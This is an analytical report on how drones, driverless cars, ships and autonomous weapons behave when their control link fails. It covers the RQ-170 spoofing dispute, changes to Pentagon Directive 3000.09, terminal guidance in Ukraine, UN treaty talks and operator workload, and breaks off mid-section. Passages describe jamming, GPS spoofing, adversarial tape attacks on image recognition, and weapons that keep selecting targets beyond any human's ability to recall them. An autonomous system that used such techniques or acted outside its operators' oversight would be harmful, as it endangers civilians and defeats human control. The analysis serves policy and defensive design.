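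A machine that disables itself may lock its weapon, erase its keys and recordings, or shut down its motors. An operator can unlock a weapon once contact returns. Erasing the keys protects the rest of the fleet if an enemy finds the machine, but it also shuts out the machine's own operator. An aircraft that shuts down its motors falls on whatever is below. If a drone destroys itself whenever contact is lost, an attacker can destroy it with a few minutes of interference. Designers should therefore reserve irreversible steps for cases where capture is both likely and worse than losing the machine.

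Most designers combine these behaviours in a sequence. A drone might hover for 30 seconds while it tries its other channels, then return, then land early if the battery won't last. This works well when contact is lost by accident, but an adversary who learns the sequence can prepare for each step. Giving the machine several approved return routes and letting it pick one at random makes an ambush harder, but it also makes the machine harder for everyone else to avoid. A military force can share the set of routes with its own controllers and keep it from the enemy, whereas a delivery company flying over a city usually benefits more from being predictable.

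### One lost link, three machines

Suppose three machines lose contact for ten minutes: the engineer's survey drone under a bridge, a driverless taxi in a road tunnel, and an armed drone on its way to a truck that an operator approved as its target two minutes earlier.

| Behaviour | Survey drone under a bridge | Taxi in a tunnel | Armed drone near its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Works briefly, then the drone may drift into a girder | Blocks the lane | Gives air defences time to shoot |
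| Return | Climbs into the bridge deck | Has no room to turn round | Brings a live explosive back over friendly troops |
| Land or stop | Lands in the river | Blocks the lane | Leaves a weapon for the enemy to find |
| Continue the plan | Works if the engineer has checked the route | Takes the car out of the tunnel | May hit someone who arrived after the approval |
| Seek contact | Works if the drone backs out before it climbs | Takes the car towards the exit | May expose the drone to detection |
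| Disable itself | Falls into the river | Strands the passengers | Falls with its explosive on board |

Every behaviour in the table goes badly for at least one machine, and two that suit the taxi are risky for the armed drone.

For the survey drone under the bridge, the standard return routine is among the worst choices, because it begins with a climb towards the deck. The deck also blocks satellite signals, so the drone may not have an accurate enough position fix to hover for long. It would do better to back out slowly the way it came in, guided by its camera, and begin the usual return only when it has open sky above it. The engineer has to select that routine before the flight, because a drone without upward-facing sensors can't detect the deck.

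In the tunnel, losing contact may not be a sign of trouble. Rock and concrete block radio signals, so a taxi that stopped whenever it lost contact would stop in every tunnel without its own transmitters. A car stopped there could be hit from behind or get in the way of ambulances. The taxi should normally drive on and, if it still needs to stop, do so at the first safe place outside. But if the traffic ahead has stopped because of smoke, driving on takes the passengers towards a fire, and the car can't reach its remote adviser, who is there to help with unusual situations like this. One remedy is for the car to check its link and the traffic reports before it enters, and take another road if either raises doubts.

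The armed drone also has a problem of authority. Its operator approved a strike on a truck at a particular place and time, but ten minutes later the truck may have driven off or a bus may have parked beside it, and nobody can call the drone back. Turning round may not be safe either, since troops on its own side may be unable to tell it from an enemy drone. The software can at least refuse all new targets, lock the weapon once the approval expires, and fly the drone to an area that planners chose beforehand because a crash there would hurt few people. Whether the drone should be allowed to finish the approved strike depends largely on how reliably it can recognise the truck.

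The right behaviour can change several times in a single trip. Whoever plans the route therefore has to decide what the machine should do if it loses contact on each stretch, much as an airline pilot chooses alternative airports before departure.

### The capture of the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone that had been flying from Afghanistan. It may be the best-known case of an adversary exploiting a lost-link routine, but the two governments have never agreed on what happened. Iran announced the capture on 4 December, and its state television showed the nearly intact aircraft four days later.

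Iranian media first reported that the armed forces had shot the drone down, but officials then credited electronic warfare. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that month that specialists had jammed the control link, which made the aircraft switch to autopilot and begin its return routine. The engineer said they then fed it false satellite navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran at a location its software identified as its home base.

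American officials said the operators had lost control of the drone because of a malfunction, and reported no sign of hostile action. President Obama asked for the aircraft back, and Iran refused.

The good condition of the airframe fits the Iranian account. The footage hid the underside, which the engineer said was damaged because the landing site and the real base differed slightly in height. A rough landing after a malfunction would also damage the underside, so the damage favours neither explanation. The main objection to the Iranian account is that the drone should have been hard to deceive. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are far harder to imitate than civil ones. A drone of this kind would normally also carry inertial sensors, which track its movement without any outside signal, and its software should have rejected a false satellite position that disagreed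 with them. Iran has published no data that would let outsiders check its account.

The American account is also incomplete. If the drone had lost only its link, a working return routine would have taken it back to Afghanistan. Something else must have gone wrong, and the public statements don't explain what.

In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false navigation signals to push a small helicopter drone off its position, which showed that the second half of the Iranian story is possible in principle. But the drone relied on unencrypted civil signals, so the test is weak evidence about military aircraft.

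Whichever account is right, a machine can only return to where its navigation system calculates home to be. A designer can compare the satellite position with inertial sensors and a camera's view of the ground, and program the drone not to land if they don't match. The extra equipment adds weight, and the designer still has to decide what the drone should do next when its position is unreliable.

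### Rules for civil drones, cars and ships

Civil aviation rules generally require a plan for a lost link and leave its content to the operator. Under Part 107, the American rule for small drones, the pilot must make sure the aircraft poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. The European Union's 2019 product rules go further, requiring several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others.

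Predictability matters when a drone loses its control link, because air traffic controllers can't speak to anyone able to steer it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions for controllers in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice it withdrew six months later after moving the material into the controllers' standing order. Another FAA notice required applicants for permission to fly to describe their procedure for a lost control link. With that description, controllers can clear the airspace along the drone's path.

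Flights beyond the pilot's sight depend most on these plans, because nobody nearby is watching the aircraft. Part 107 normally requires the pilot or an observer to see the drone, so companies that fly farther have needed a waiver or an exemption. In August 2025 the regulator proposed Part 108, a general rule for such flights. It is designed for highly automated drones that a person oversees without steering by hand. A presidential order had called for a final version by about February 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need individual permission, and each permission can include its own lost-link conditions.

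For road vehicles, the central idea is the minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of SAE International's standard on driving automation describes it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A highly automated car has to reach this state without help from a person. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also uses the minimal risk condition, and lets a car leave it only after the car's own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

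Under the SAE definition, a car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane, pulling off the road or driving back to a depot. A taxi standing in a tunnel may therefore have reached one, even though the risk there is high. The standard doesn't automatically require a car to stop when it loses its link, because a remote adviser isn't doing the driving. The car has to stop if the manufacturer or the regulator has made the link a condition of operating. California did so in 2018, when its rules for testing driverless cars required a working connection to a remote operator.

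The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory version in force from 2032. Drafts of the code centre on a fallback state, designed in advance, that the ship enters when it can't stay within its operating limits. A suitable fallback depends heavily on where the ship is. A ship that loses contact in mid-ocean can hold its course or drift for hours, but one in a narrow harbour channel may have only minutes before it runs aground, and an anchor helps only in shallow water.

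Other ships also need to know when a ship has lost contact with its operator. Under the international collision rules, a vessel that can't manoeuvre shows two red lights at night, one above the other, and most other vessels must keep out of its way. A ship that has lost contact but can still steer itself doesn't fit that category well.

In all three fields, the rules treat a lost link mainly as a fault. They emphasise predictable behaviour, which protects bystanders and is the right approach if the fault is accidental. A company that faces deliberate jamming has to work out for itself how an attacker might exploit this predictability.

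### What the Pentagon requires of weapons

Directive 3000.09, which sets American rules for weapons, requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but it doesn't apply to unarmed drones like the RQ-170.

The main fallback rule in the Department of Defense's 2023 text requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon whose link has been cut can't obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

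Suppose an autonomous weapon has approval to attack radar transmitters inside a certain square for 20 minutes, and jamming cuts its link after five. Under the rule, it may keep selecting and attacking radars for the remaining 15 minutes as long as it stays within its limits, unless its commanders made contact one of the conditions. The directive doesn't specify what the weapon does after it ends the engagement. It might fly home, land or crash into an empty field, and the designers have to decide that separately.

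The 2023 directive added the area limit to the 2012 text, which had mentioned only time. Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the change means the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. When a weapon has lost contact with its operator, such limits are the main thing left of the operator's intentions, so their size matters. A square 200 km wide may contain several towns, and constrains the weapon far less than a square 2 km wide covering an airfield.

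The directive doesn't require a working link. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement over the use of force doesn't have to mean manual control. A commander can exercise that judgement before launch by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

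Another change in 2023 made some weapons more dependent on a link. Both versions exempt certain supervised defensive weapons, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, from review by senior officials. Scharre points out that under the old text these weapons had to be in the same place as people, who could switch them off by hand if they malfunctioned. The new text also exempts weapons that defend a base from elsewhere over a network, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The exemption covers only weapons that attack equipment, not people. A remote supervisor can't switch a weapon off by hand, so an attacker who cuts the network takes away the means of stopping it. These weapons need a lost-link behaviour more than most, but senior officials don't have to review it.

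Critics have also objected to softer wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that tests once had to "ensure" that weapons met the requirements and now have to provide "sufficient confidence", and Scharre agrees that this is a weaker standard. Human Rights Watch also criticises the removal of references to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That objection is less convincing for control attacks, because the old phrase describes a hijacking, while the new text refers in several places to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers jamming.

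### The sentence on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves "in the event of degraded or lost communications". They could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2017 update did not change the substance of this rule.

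That sentence is absent from the 2023 version. Scharre, who annotated only the most significant changes, doesn't mention the deletion, and neither does Human Rights Watch. Scharre may have thought it changed nothing of substance, and there is a reasonable case for that view.

The 2023 text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also requires senior review for any weapon with a mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A drone programmed to choose its own targets once contact is lost has such a mode, so its makers must seek approval. Under the 2012 rule, too, a weapon that didn't comply had to go through the review, but senior officials could still approve it.

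Deleting the sentence still weakened the rules, because the current definition depends on what designers intend, while the deleted sentence concerned what the weapon does when communications fail. For example, a programming error that appears only when the link drops might cause a drone to begin picking new targets. Nobody would have intended that mode, so nobody would have submitted it for review. The general requirements on testing and failure should catch the error, but testers have to think of the case themselves, whereas the old text described it. The requirements also call only for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

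Little is publicly known about the review, which is now a more important safeguard. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In 2023 an official declined to discuss individual systems. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the old text, three senior officials had to request a waiver together, but Scharre reads the new wording as allowing any one of them to do so. A waiver doesn't remove the separate rule about ending an engagement that goes beyond its limits.

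According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Pentagon must also notify Congress of waivers and give the defence committees an explanation of any change to the directive within 30 days.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The third of those duties will apply to the update that the White House ordered in June. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline or, with no new wording to compare, whether the rules on ending engagements or lost communications will change.

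The White House memorandum ordering the update doesn't mention lost communications, so it's unclear whether it supports restoring the deleted sentence. It requires AI systems to be controllable and says that the update must ensure they "respect the chain of command". Those requirements are an argument for restoring the sentence, because nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that goes on choosing targets after its link has failed. But the memorandum also calls for faster adoption and the removal of barriers to it. It provides for a classified annex, so some of the policy may never become public.

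US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing would be particularly harmful for lost-link behaviour, because faults tend to appear only when testers cut the link at awkward moments, and trying many such moments takes time.

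## Does more autonomy on board solve the problem?

Designers can also respond to control attacks by moving decisions from the operator to the machine, so that it can run longer without input. The usual argument for this is that jammers will cut control links, and a machine that needs no link will keep working when they do. The argument works well for steering and navigation, but much less well for choosing what to attack.

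### How often the link fails, and when

In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute, assumes that jamming will occur. The war in Ukraine supports this assumption, at least near the front.

But a link that sometimes fails can still be used the rest of the time. Fibre-optic drones stay connected through heavy jamming. A radio link may work for most of a flight and fail near the end, when the drone drops behind trees and gets closer to the jammers that protect its target. Links can also fail without enemy interference. The Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal and can lose the signal in a sharp turn or steep dive, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian report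 on comments that drone analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko made to Business Insider. If the link fails only in the last few seconds, software has to take over only for those seconds, and the operator can still make every earlier decision.

A link that nobody could jam would slow the move to autonomy but wouldn't stop it, because armies also want to operate more drones with fewer people. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics says in the same report that autonomy lets one operator control more drones at once, which matters to an outnumbered army. Bondar and Mande similarly note in the CSIS brief that a single strike takes three to six people, and call software "the only way out".

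### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who serves with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, said in August 2026 that a large share of modern Ukrainian drones have a target lock, the most common form of terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The onboard software then follows it from one video frame to the next and corrects the drone's course until impact, with or without the link. Some manufacturers build target lock into a drone, as F-Drones does with its LITAVR. Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells it as a module that fits several types of drone.

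The best-known hit rates come from Bondar, who estimated in an earlier CSIS report from March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At those rates an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. But these are round estimates, not the results of a trial comparing drones with and without the software under the same jamming.

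A calculation with invented numbers shows why the higher figure needs care. Suppose half of all drones get far enough for the pilot to mark a target, the link then survives the last stretch 30 percent of the time, and a pilot with a working link hits 80 percent of the time. Without terminal guidance, 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 12 percent, of drones hit their targets. If the software is as accurate as the pilot and needs no link, the result rises to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. That is more than three times as high but still far below 70 percent, because the software can't help a drone that crashes, gets shot down or loses its link before the pilot has marked a target. With the same accuracy, about 94 percent of drones would have to get far enough for the pilot to mark a target before 75 percent could hit. The published range therefore probably describes favourable conditions or leaves out the drones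 that crews lose early.

An operator who marks the target from farther away shortens the part of the flight that depends on the link. But at that distance the target fills only a few pixels, so the software can more easily lose it or drift to something similar nearby. The operator also knows less about what he has marked.

Navigation without satellites deals with the earlier part of the flight. 24 Канал reports that some Ukrainian drones use a camera and software that matches the ground below with stored satellite images. Between matches, the drone estimates its position from inertial sensors, whose errors build up quickly. A constant error of *b* in measured acceleration causes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.01 m/s², the position is 18 m out after one minute and 1.8 km out after ten. Each successful match removes the accumulated error, so the drone can navigate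 a long flight if it passes over recognisable ground often enough. Open water, fresh snow and darkness make matching harder.

Automation has gone furthest in drones that hunt other drones. Ukraine's defence ministry has said it can automate up to 95 percent of an interception, leaving the operator only to designate the target. That figure is the share of the work done by software, not the success rate. It excludes the choice of target, which is the decision at the centre of the dispute over autonomous weapons. Zhluktenko stressed in August that Ukrainian drones weren't yet fully autonomous and that operators still made the final choice of target.

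### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

The CSIS brief is inconsistent about whether fully autonomous drones are already in use. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy, by which they mean a drone that receives only a goal, then plans its own route, navigates without satellites, identifies a target and chooses how to strike it. But later in the brief they warn that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine" and learning from every engagement.

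Both statements can be true if "fully autonomous" means only that a weapon selects and attacks targets without further help, as in Directive 3000.09. A drone could do that along a route a person had planned. But Bondar and Mande don't draw this distinction, and their stronger wording comes in a passage urging the United States to experiment sooner. The more cautious statement is the better guide to what the technology can do.

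Sources also disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Russia's widely used Lancet as a drone that identifies targets independently, but says its AI targeting is only "reportedly" included. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons. According to Swissinfo, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could not confirm at a press conference that anyone had ever used one, although both want strict limits and so have good reason to cite a confirmed case. Video of a strike rarely settles the question, because it looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

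### What the machine depends on instead

By definition, a machine that needs no link can't lose it, but every task moved on board makes the machine depend on something else that can also fail.

| Task moved on board | What the machine depends on instead | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and steering | Motion sensors | Damage or strong wind |
| Navigation | A camera, stored maps and inertial sensors | Cloud, darkness or ground that has changed |
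| Terminal guidance | A clear view of the marked target | Smoke or a similar object nearby |
| Choosing targets | A recognition model and orders given before departure | Decoys, unfamiliar surroundings or orders that no longer fit |

For the tasks at the top, the machine only has to measure something, such as its own tilt, and a wrong measurement soon shows in how it flies. To choose a target, it has to interpret a scene, and a wrong interpretation, such as mistaking a school bus for a troop carrier, does not show in how it flies.

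People may also need the link even when the machine can operate without it. A scout drone that finds a missile launcher is no help until it reports the location, and a commander who learns of a ceasefire needs a way to reach weapons already in the air.

### Tasks approved in advance

A pre-authorised task is a middle option between constant steering and full autonomy. A person approves the task beforehand, and the machine may carry it out after losing contact. The bridge engineer could authorise the drone to photograph three named piers over the next 15 minutes while staying at least 4 m from the structure. If the link fails, the drone finishes the pictures and backs out, doing only what she has already considered.

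Corbett wants to apply this idea to war by giving machines a version of commander's intent. In the US Army, a commander's intent sets out the intended end state of an operation and the key tasks for reaching it, so that subordinates can carry on if the original plan collapses or they lose contact with headquarters. Corbett considers the key tasks the most useful part for a machine, because they are discrete and well defined. Planners can also load the machine with facts the commander considers critical, such as the positions of friendly forces.

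His example is a ground unit that has to find certain enemy systems so that artillery can destroy them. Before launch, the unit ranks the systems by importance and marks the areas where it expects to find them. It then sends up small drones with cameras and possibly weapons. Jamming soon cuts the link, so the operators can no longer fly the drones or use their cameras. The drones then fall back on the key tasks stored on board. They fly to each marked area in turn, where the software searches the video for the listed systems. If satellite navigation has failed too, the drones estimate their position from inertial sensors and a map they build of their surroundings.

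When the software recognises a listed object, it calculates the object's coordinates using trigonometry and the drone's estimate of its own position. The drone then heads back, without attacking, towards the place where jamming cut the link, and continues along a line towards its operator until contact resumes. It sends the coordinates, and the operator gives it the same intent again or a new one.

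The return is the most useful part of the design, because it puts a person back in the process before anyone fires. Flying towards the operator also helps against jamming, since it strengthens the wanted signal. But the return takes time. If the drone needs eight minutes to regain contact, a launcher driving off at 30 km/h will have moved 4 km by the time the coordinates arrive. The return is also predictable, so an enemy can prepare an ambush. And any error in the drone's estimate of its own position carries over into the target's coordinates.

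Corbett acknowledges that no single military drone yet combines the necessary abilities. Software can extract tasks from written orders, but he found little work on military orders. He also found no research that combined navigation by onboard mapping with target recognition. Turning an order into a list of tasks is probably the easiest of these problems. Knowing whether the list leaves out something that every human subordinate would have taken for granted is harder.

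That difficulty shows how far the example is from commander's intent as soldiers know it. Corbett criticises existing autonomous drones for following rigid plans, yet the drones in his example visit fixed areas in a fixed order and look for fixed types of object. A lieutenant who understood the commander's purpose might notice fresh tracks leading out of the area and follow them. The drones have a good contingency plan but don't understand that purpose. This limitation is an advantage in an armed machine, because a person can read a short list of tasks before launch and foresee most of what it permits.

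The example also avoids the hardest case because the drone does not fire its own weapon. Corbett notes that another unit would probably attack the coordinates the drone reports, so its mistake could still kill someone, but in his scenario a person can question the report first.

### Constraints written into the software

Annett and Giordano (2026), two scholars at the US National Defense University, make a more ambitious proposal in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article written for Breaking Defense in May 2026. They argue that human approval of the final strike comes too late. By then, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person chooses from the narrow set of options it has produced. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead write the commander's intent into the software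 as constraints and priorities that apply to every decision.

They describe this with the mathematics of signals. A(*f*) stands for the machine's behaviour, sorted by how quickly it changes. Low frequencies represent things that should stay stable, such as the purpose of the mission and the rules of engagement, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part according to the circumstances, like the bass and treble controls on a stereo. The result, S(*f*), is what the machine actually does.

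The idea suits a machine that may lose contact, because the machine carries the commander's limits with it. But speed of change is a poor way to tell dangerous behaviour from harmless behaviour. Swerving round a tree and switching to a new target both happen in a fraction of a second, so a filter that suppresses one will suppress the other. A designer needs limits based on the kind of action, such as a ban on switching targets without an operator. The weighting also changes with circumstances, which the machine can detect only with its own sensors after the link fails.

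If the software only gives the mission boundary a high weight, it may still choose a sufficiently valuable target outside that boundary. A firm limit, such as an expiry time or a boundary that nothing can outweigh, is easier to test. Annett and Giordano plan to develop their model with fuzzy logic, which represents control as a matter of degree, but they have reported no tests so far. Their notation is also inconsistent, since S(*f*) means the machine's actual behaviour in the text and "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption.

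### When approval goes stale

Any action approved in advance depends on the scene staying much the same. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target during the trip, but it may be back in civilian service before an autonomous weapon strikes it.

The risk grows with the delay. If such trips have on average another 30 minutes to run (again an invented figure) and are equally likely to end at any moment, about 6 percent will have ended within two minutes of approval and 28 percent within ten. The risk is low for terminal guidance, which typically acts within seconds of the operator's choice, but high for a drone that searches an area for half an hour.

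Military planners can reply that an approval can be given an expiry time suited to the target. The ICRC goes further and would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Because these objects stay military, the restriction removes much of the problem, but a tank crew may still surrender or a family may shelter beside the wreck. It would also prevent autonomous weapons from attacking many of the vans and pickup trucks that armies use near the front, which is a real military disadvantage.

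### Mistakes that nobody can call off

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, accepts that lost communications are the strongest practical argument for autonomy, because a drone that loses its link can continue its mission only if it can act alone. But the group argues that the lost link is also a reason not to let the drone kill on its own, since nobody can recall it if it has made a mistake.

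When the link is cut, no one can recall a drone that searches for its own targets, and it may fly for an hour and strike somewhere its operator never looked. Armies have always used weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells, but a shell lands within a minute or two, roughly where someone aimed it. Autonomous drones can also repeat an error on a larger scale than a tired gunner, who makes one mistake at a time. If recognition software confuses a type of tractor with a rocket launcher, every drone running it will make the same mistake, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and no one can stop the rest without a working link.

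Even without restoring the link, designers can limit the damage by restricting the time and area in which drones operate and by allowing each drone only one engagement. These measures cap the harm from a mistake but can't correct the mistake.

The group also proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. If the operator's silence counts as refusal, an enemy can prevent every strike by jamming the link. If it counts as consent, a weapon whose link is cut can attack without the operator ever seeing the request. For offensive weapons, treating silence as refusal is better because a failed strike is usually easier to put right than a wrongful one, but a force that adopts this rule has to accept that jamming will sometimes stop its strikes.

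### Attacks on the machine's perception

An enemy who can no longer jam the operator's link will try to mislead the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research in which a few pieces of tape made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Software can fail without an enemy's help, too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how recognition accuracy can drop sharply when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. For example, a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Testing can miss this, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on one test range may make it worse elsewhere. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing images, was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine early in Russia's full-scale invasion,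 because its training data came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It became more useful after its developers added images from Ukraine.

But decoys can fool the operator too. The group claims that humans can recognise attacks that algorithms can't. This is clearly true of tape on a road sign, but much less certain for a good decoy in a grainy picture. Deception takes more work than jamming in one respect, because a decoy protects only what is near it. But once an enemy finds a disguise that fools one copy of the software, the same disguise will fool the other copies until someone retrains them.

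Autonomy therefore changes what an enemy has to defeat. If a force has both a link and capable onboard software, the enemy must defeat both, and the operator can catch some of the software's errors while the link lasts. A force that removes the operator altogether loses that check even when nobody is jamming.

### The reward for dropping approval first

The most troubling objection to more autonomy is that if jamming stops drones that wait for human approval but not drones that choose for themselves, each army gains by removing the human before the other does. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has described governments' position as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. In this game theory problem, each of two players does better by abandoning cooperation whatever the other does, but both end up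 worse off than if both had cooperated.

Many in the military world conclude that their own side must not fall behind. Bondar and Mande write in the CSIS brief that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning in combat while others deliberate. They also argue that robots keep soldiers out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the crew of two. Bondar and Mande propose experimenting now on American training ranges, where mistakes do less harm than in battle.

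Simmons-Edler and colleagues see the same competition as a danger in itself. Since nobody knows how important AI weapons will be, governments may overestimate their importance for fear of investing too little, and rivals then respond to each other's spending.

The strength of the dilemma depends on how much an army gains by dropping operator approval, compared with its next best option. Against a parked aircraft or a bunker, it gains little, because the operator can select the target before the drone enters the jammed area and terminal guidance can then steer the drone to it. Against vehicles moving far behind the front, it may gain much more, because nobody can mark them in advance. Dropping approval can also hurt the army that does it, for example when drones attack its own troops or are wasted on decoys. Better links, fibre and terminal guidance all reduce the incentive to drop approval,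 so they are useful to both supporters of a treaty and generals who oppose one.

### The limits that the Red Cross wants

In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and on those that target people directly. It isn't asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, its representative Laurent Gisel stressed in August, according to Al-Monitor (2026). For the others, it wants limits on the type of target, on the duration, scale and area of operation, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants effective human supervision, so that people can intervene in time and deactivate the weapon.

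The last requirement conflicts with the argument for autonomy under jamming, because a supervisor can't intervene over a link that an enemy has cut. Read strictly, the rule would forbid a weapon to keep selecting targets after losing contact, so the weapon would have to stop by itself. Terminal guidance against a target that a person has just chosen would be less of a problem, because the remaining flight is so short. In August the ICRC proposed adding two provisions to the UN's draft text, a ban on anti-personnel systems and the restriction to military objects, but neither covers what a weapon may do once its link has failed. A future agreement should settle this explicitly, since armies will most want an exception when they have lost the link.

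Simmons-Edler and colleagues are dissatisfied with both camps. They argue that labels such as "human in the loop" don't describe how weapons behave, because the same drone may wait for approval on one mission and act alone on the next. They would apply stricter oversight to any system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions to use lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. This would include much of the software that defenders of human control find acceptable, but not the old radar-hunting Harpy, which chose its own targets by simple, predictable rules.

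The same flexibility makes any treaty hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for an operator, and an update can quickly change whether it does. Limits on things they can observe, such as how long a weapon can fly or what kinds of target it attacks, would be somewhat easier to check.

### The UN talks after November 2026

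Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that already bans blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. An expert group ended three years of work on 5 September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch calls significantly watered down, although a record number of states by then supported negotiating binding rules.

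A review conference in Geneva in November had to decide whether those negotiations should begin. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a looser test than being ready to sign. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

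The talks ran past their Friday deadline into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night from a pro-treaty viewpoint. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that wording. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

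The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could adopt a treaty outside the convention without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

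## Can operators be overwhelmed or attacked while the channel still works?

An operator can fail to direct a machine even when the link works perfectly in both directions, because the operator is busy with another machine, has taken cover, or is looking at false information. Deliberately causing this is a control attack, even if the attacker never interferes with the radio link. Onboard autonomy makes such an attack more rewarding because it lets one person supervise many machines, which then all depend on that person's time.

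### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can control, from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. Olsen and Wood showed how to measure fan-out in *Fan-out*, and *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) later used these two quantities to estimate it.

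While one machine runs alone, the operator can attend to the others, one interaction time each. Counting the machine that has the operator's attention, this gives:

**fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1**

A drone that can work alone for nine and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 20. A drone that a pilot flies by hand has a neglect time near zero, so its fan-out is 1.

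The formula assumes that machines need the operator one at a time, but real requests arrive in bunches. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest team one person can manage also depends on how much the two times vary and on the order in which the operator serves the robots. This team size was never below fan-out and was sometimes above it, so fan-out is better used as a planning estimate than as a maximum.

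### When requests surge

Suppose 1,000 driverless taxis each request help once an hour and each request takes an operator 30 seconds (these figures are invented). Twelve operators can handle 1,440 requests an hour, so they are busy about 70 percent of the time and few cars wait long.

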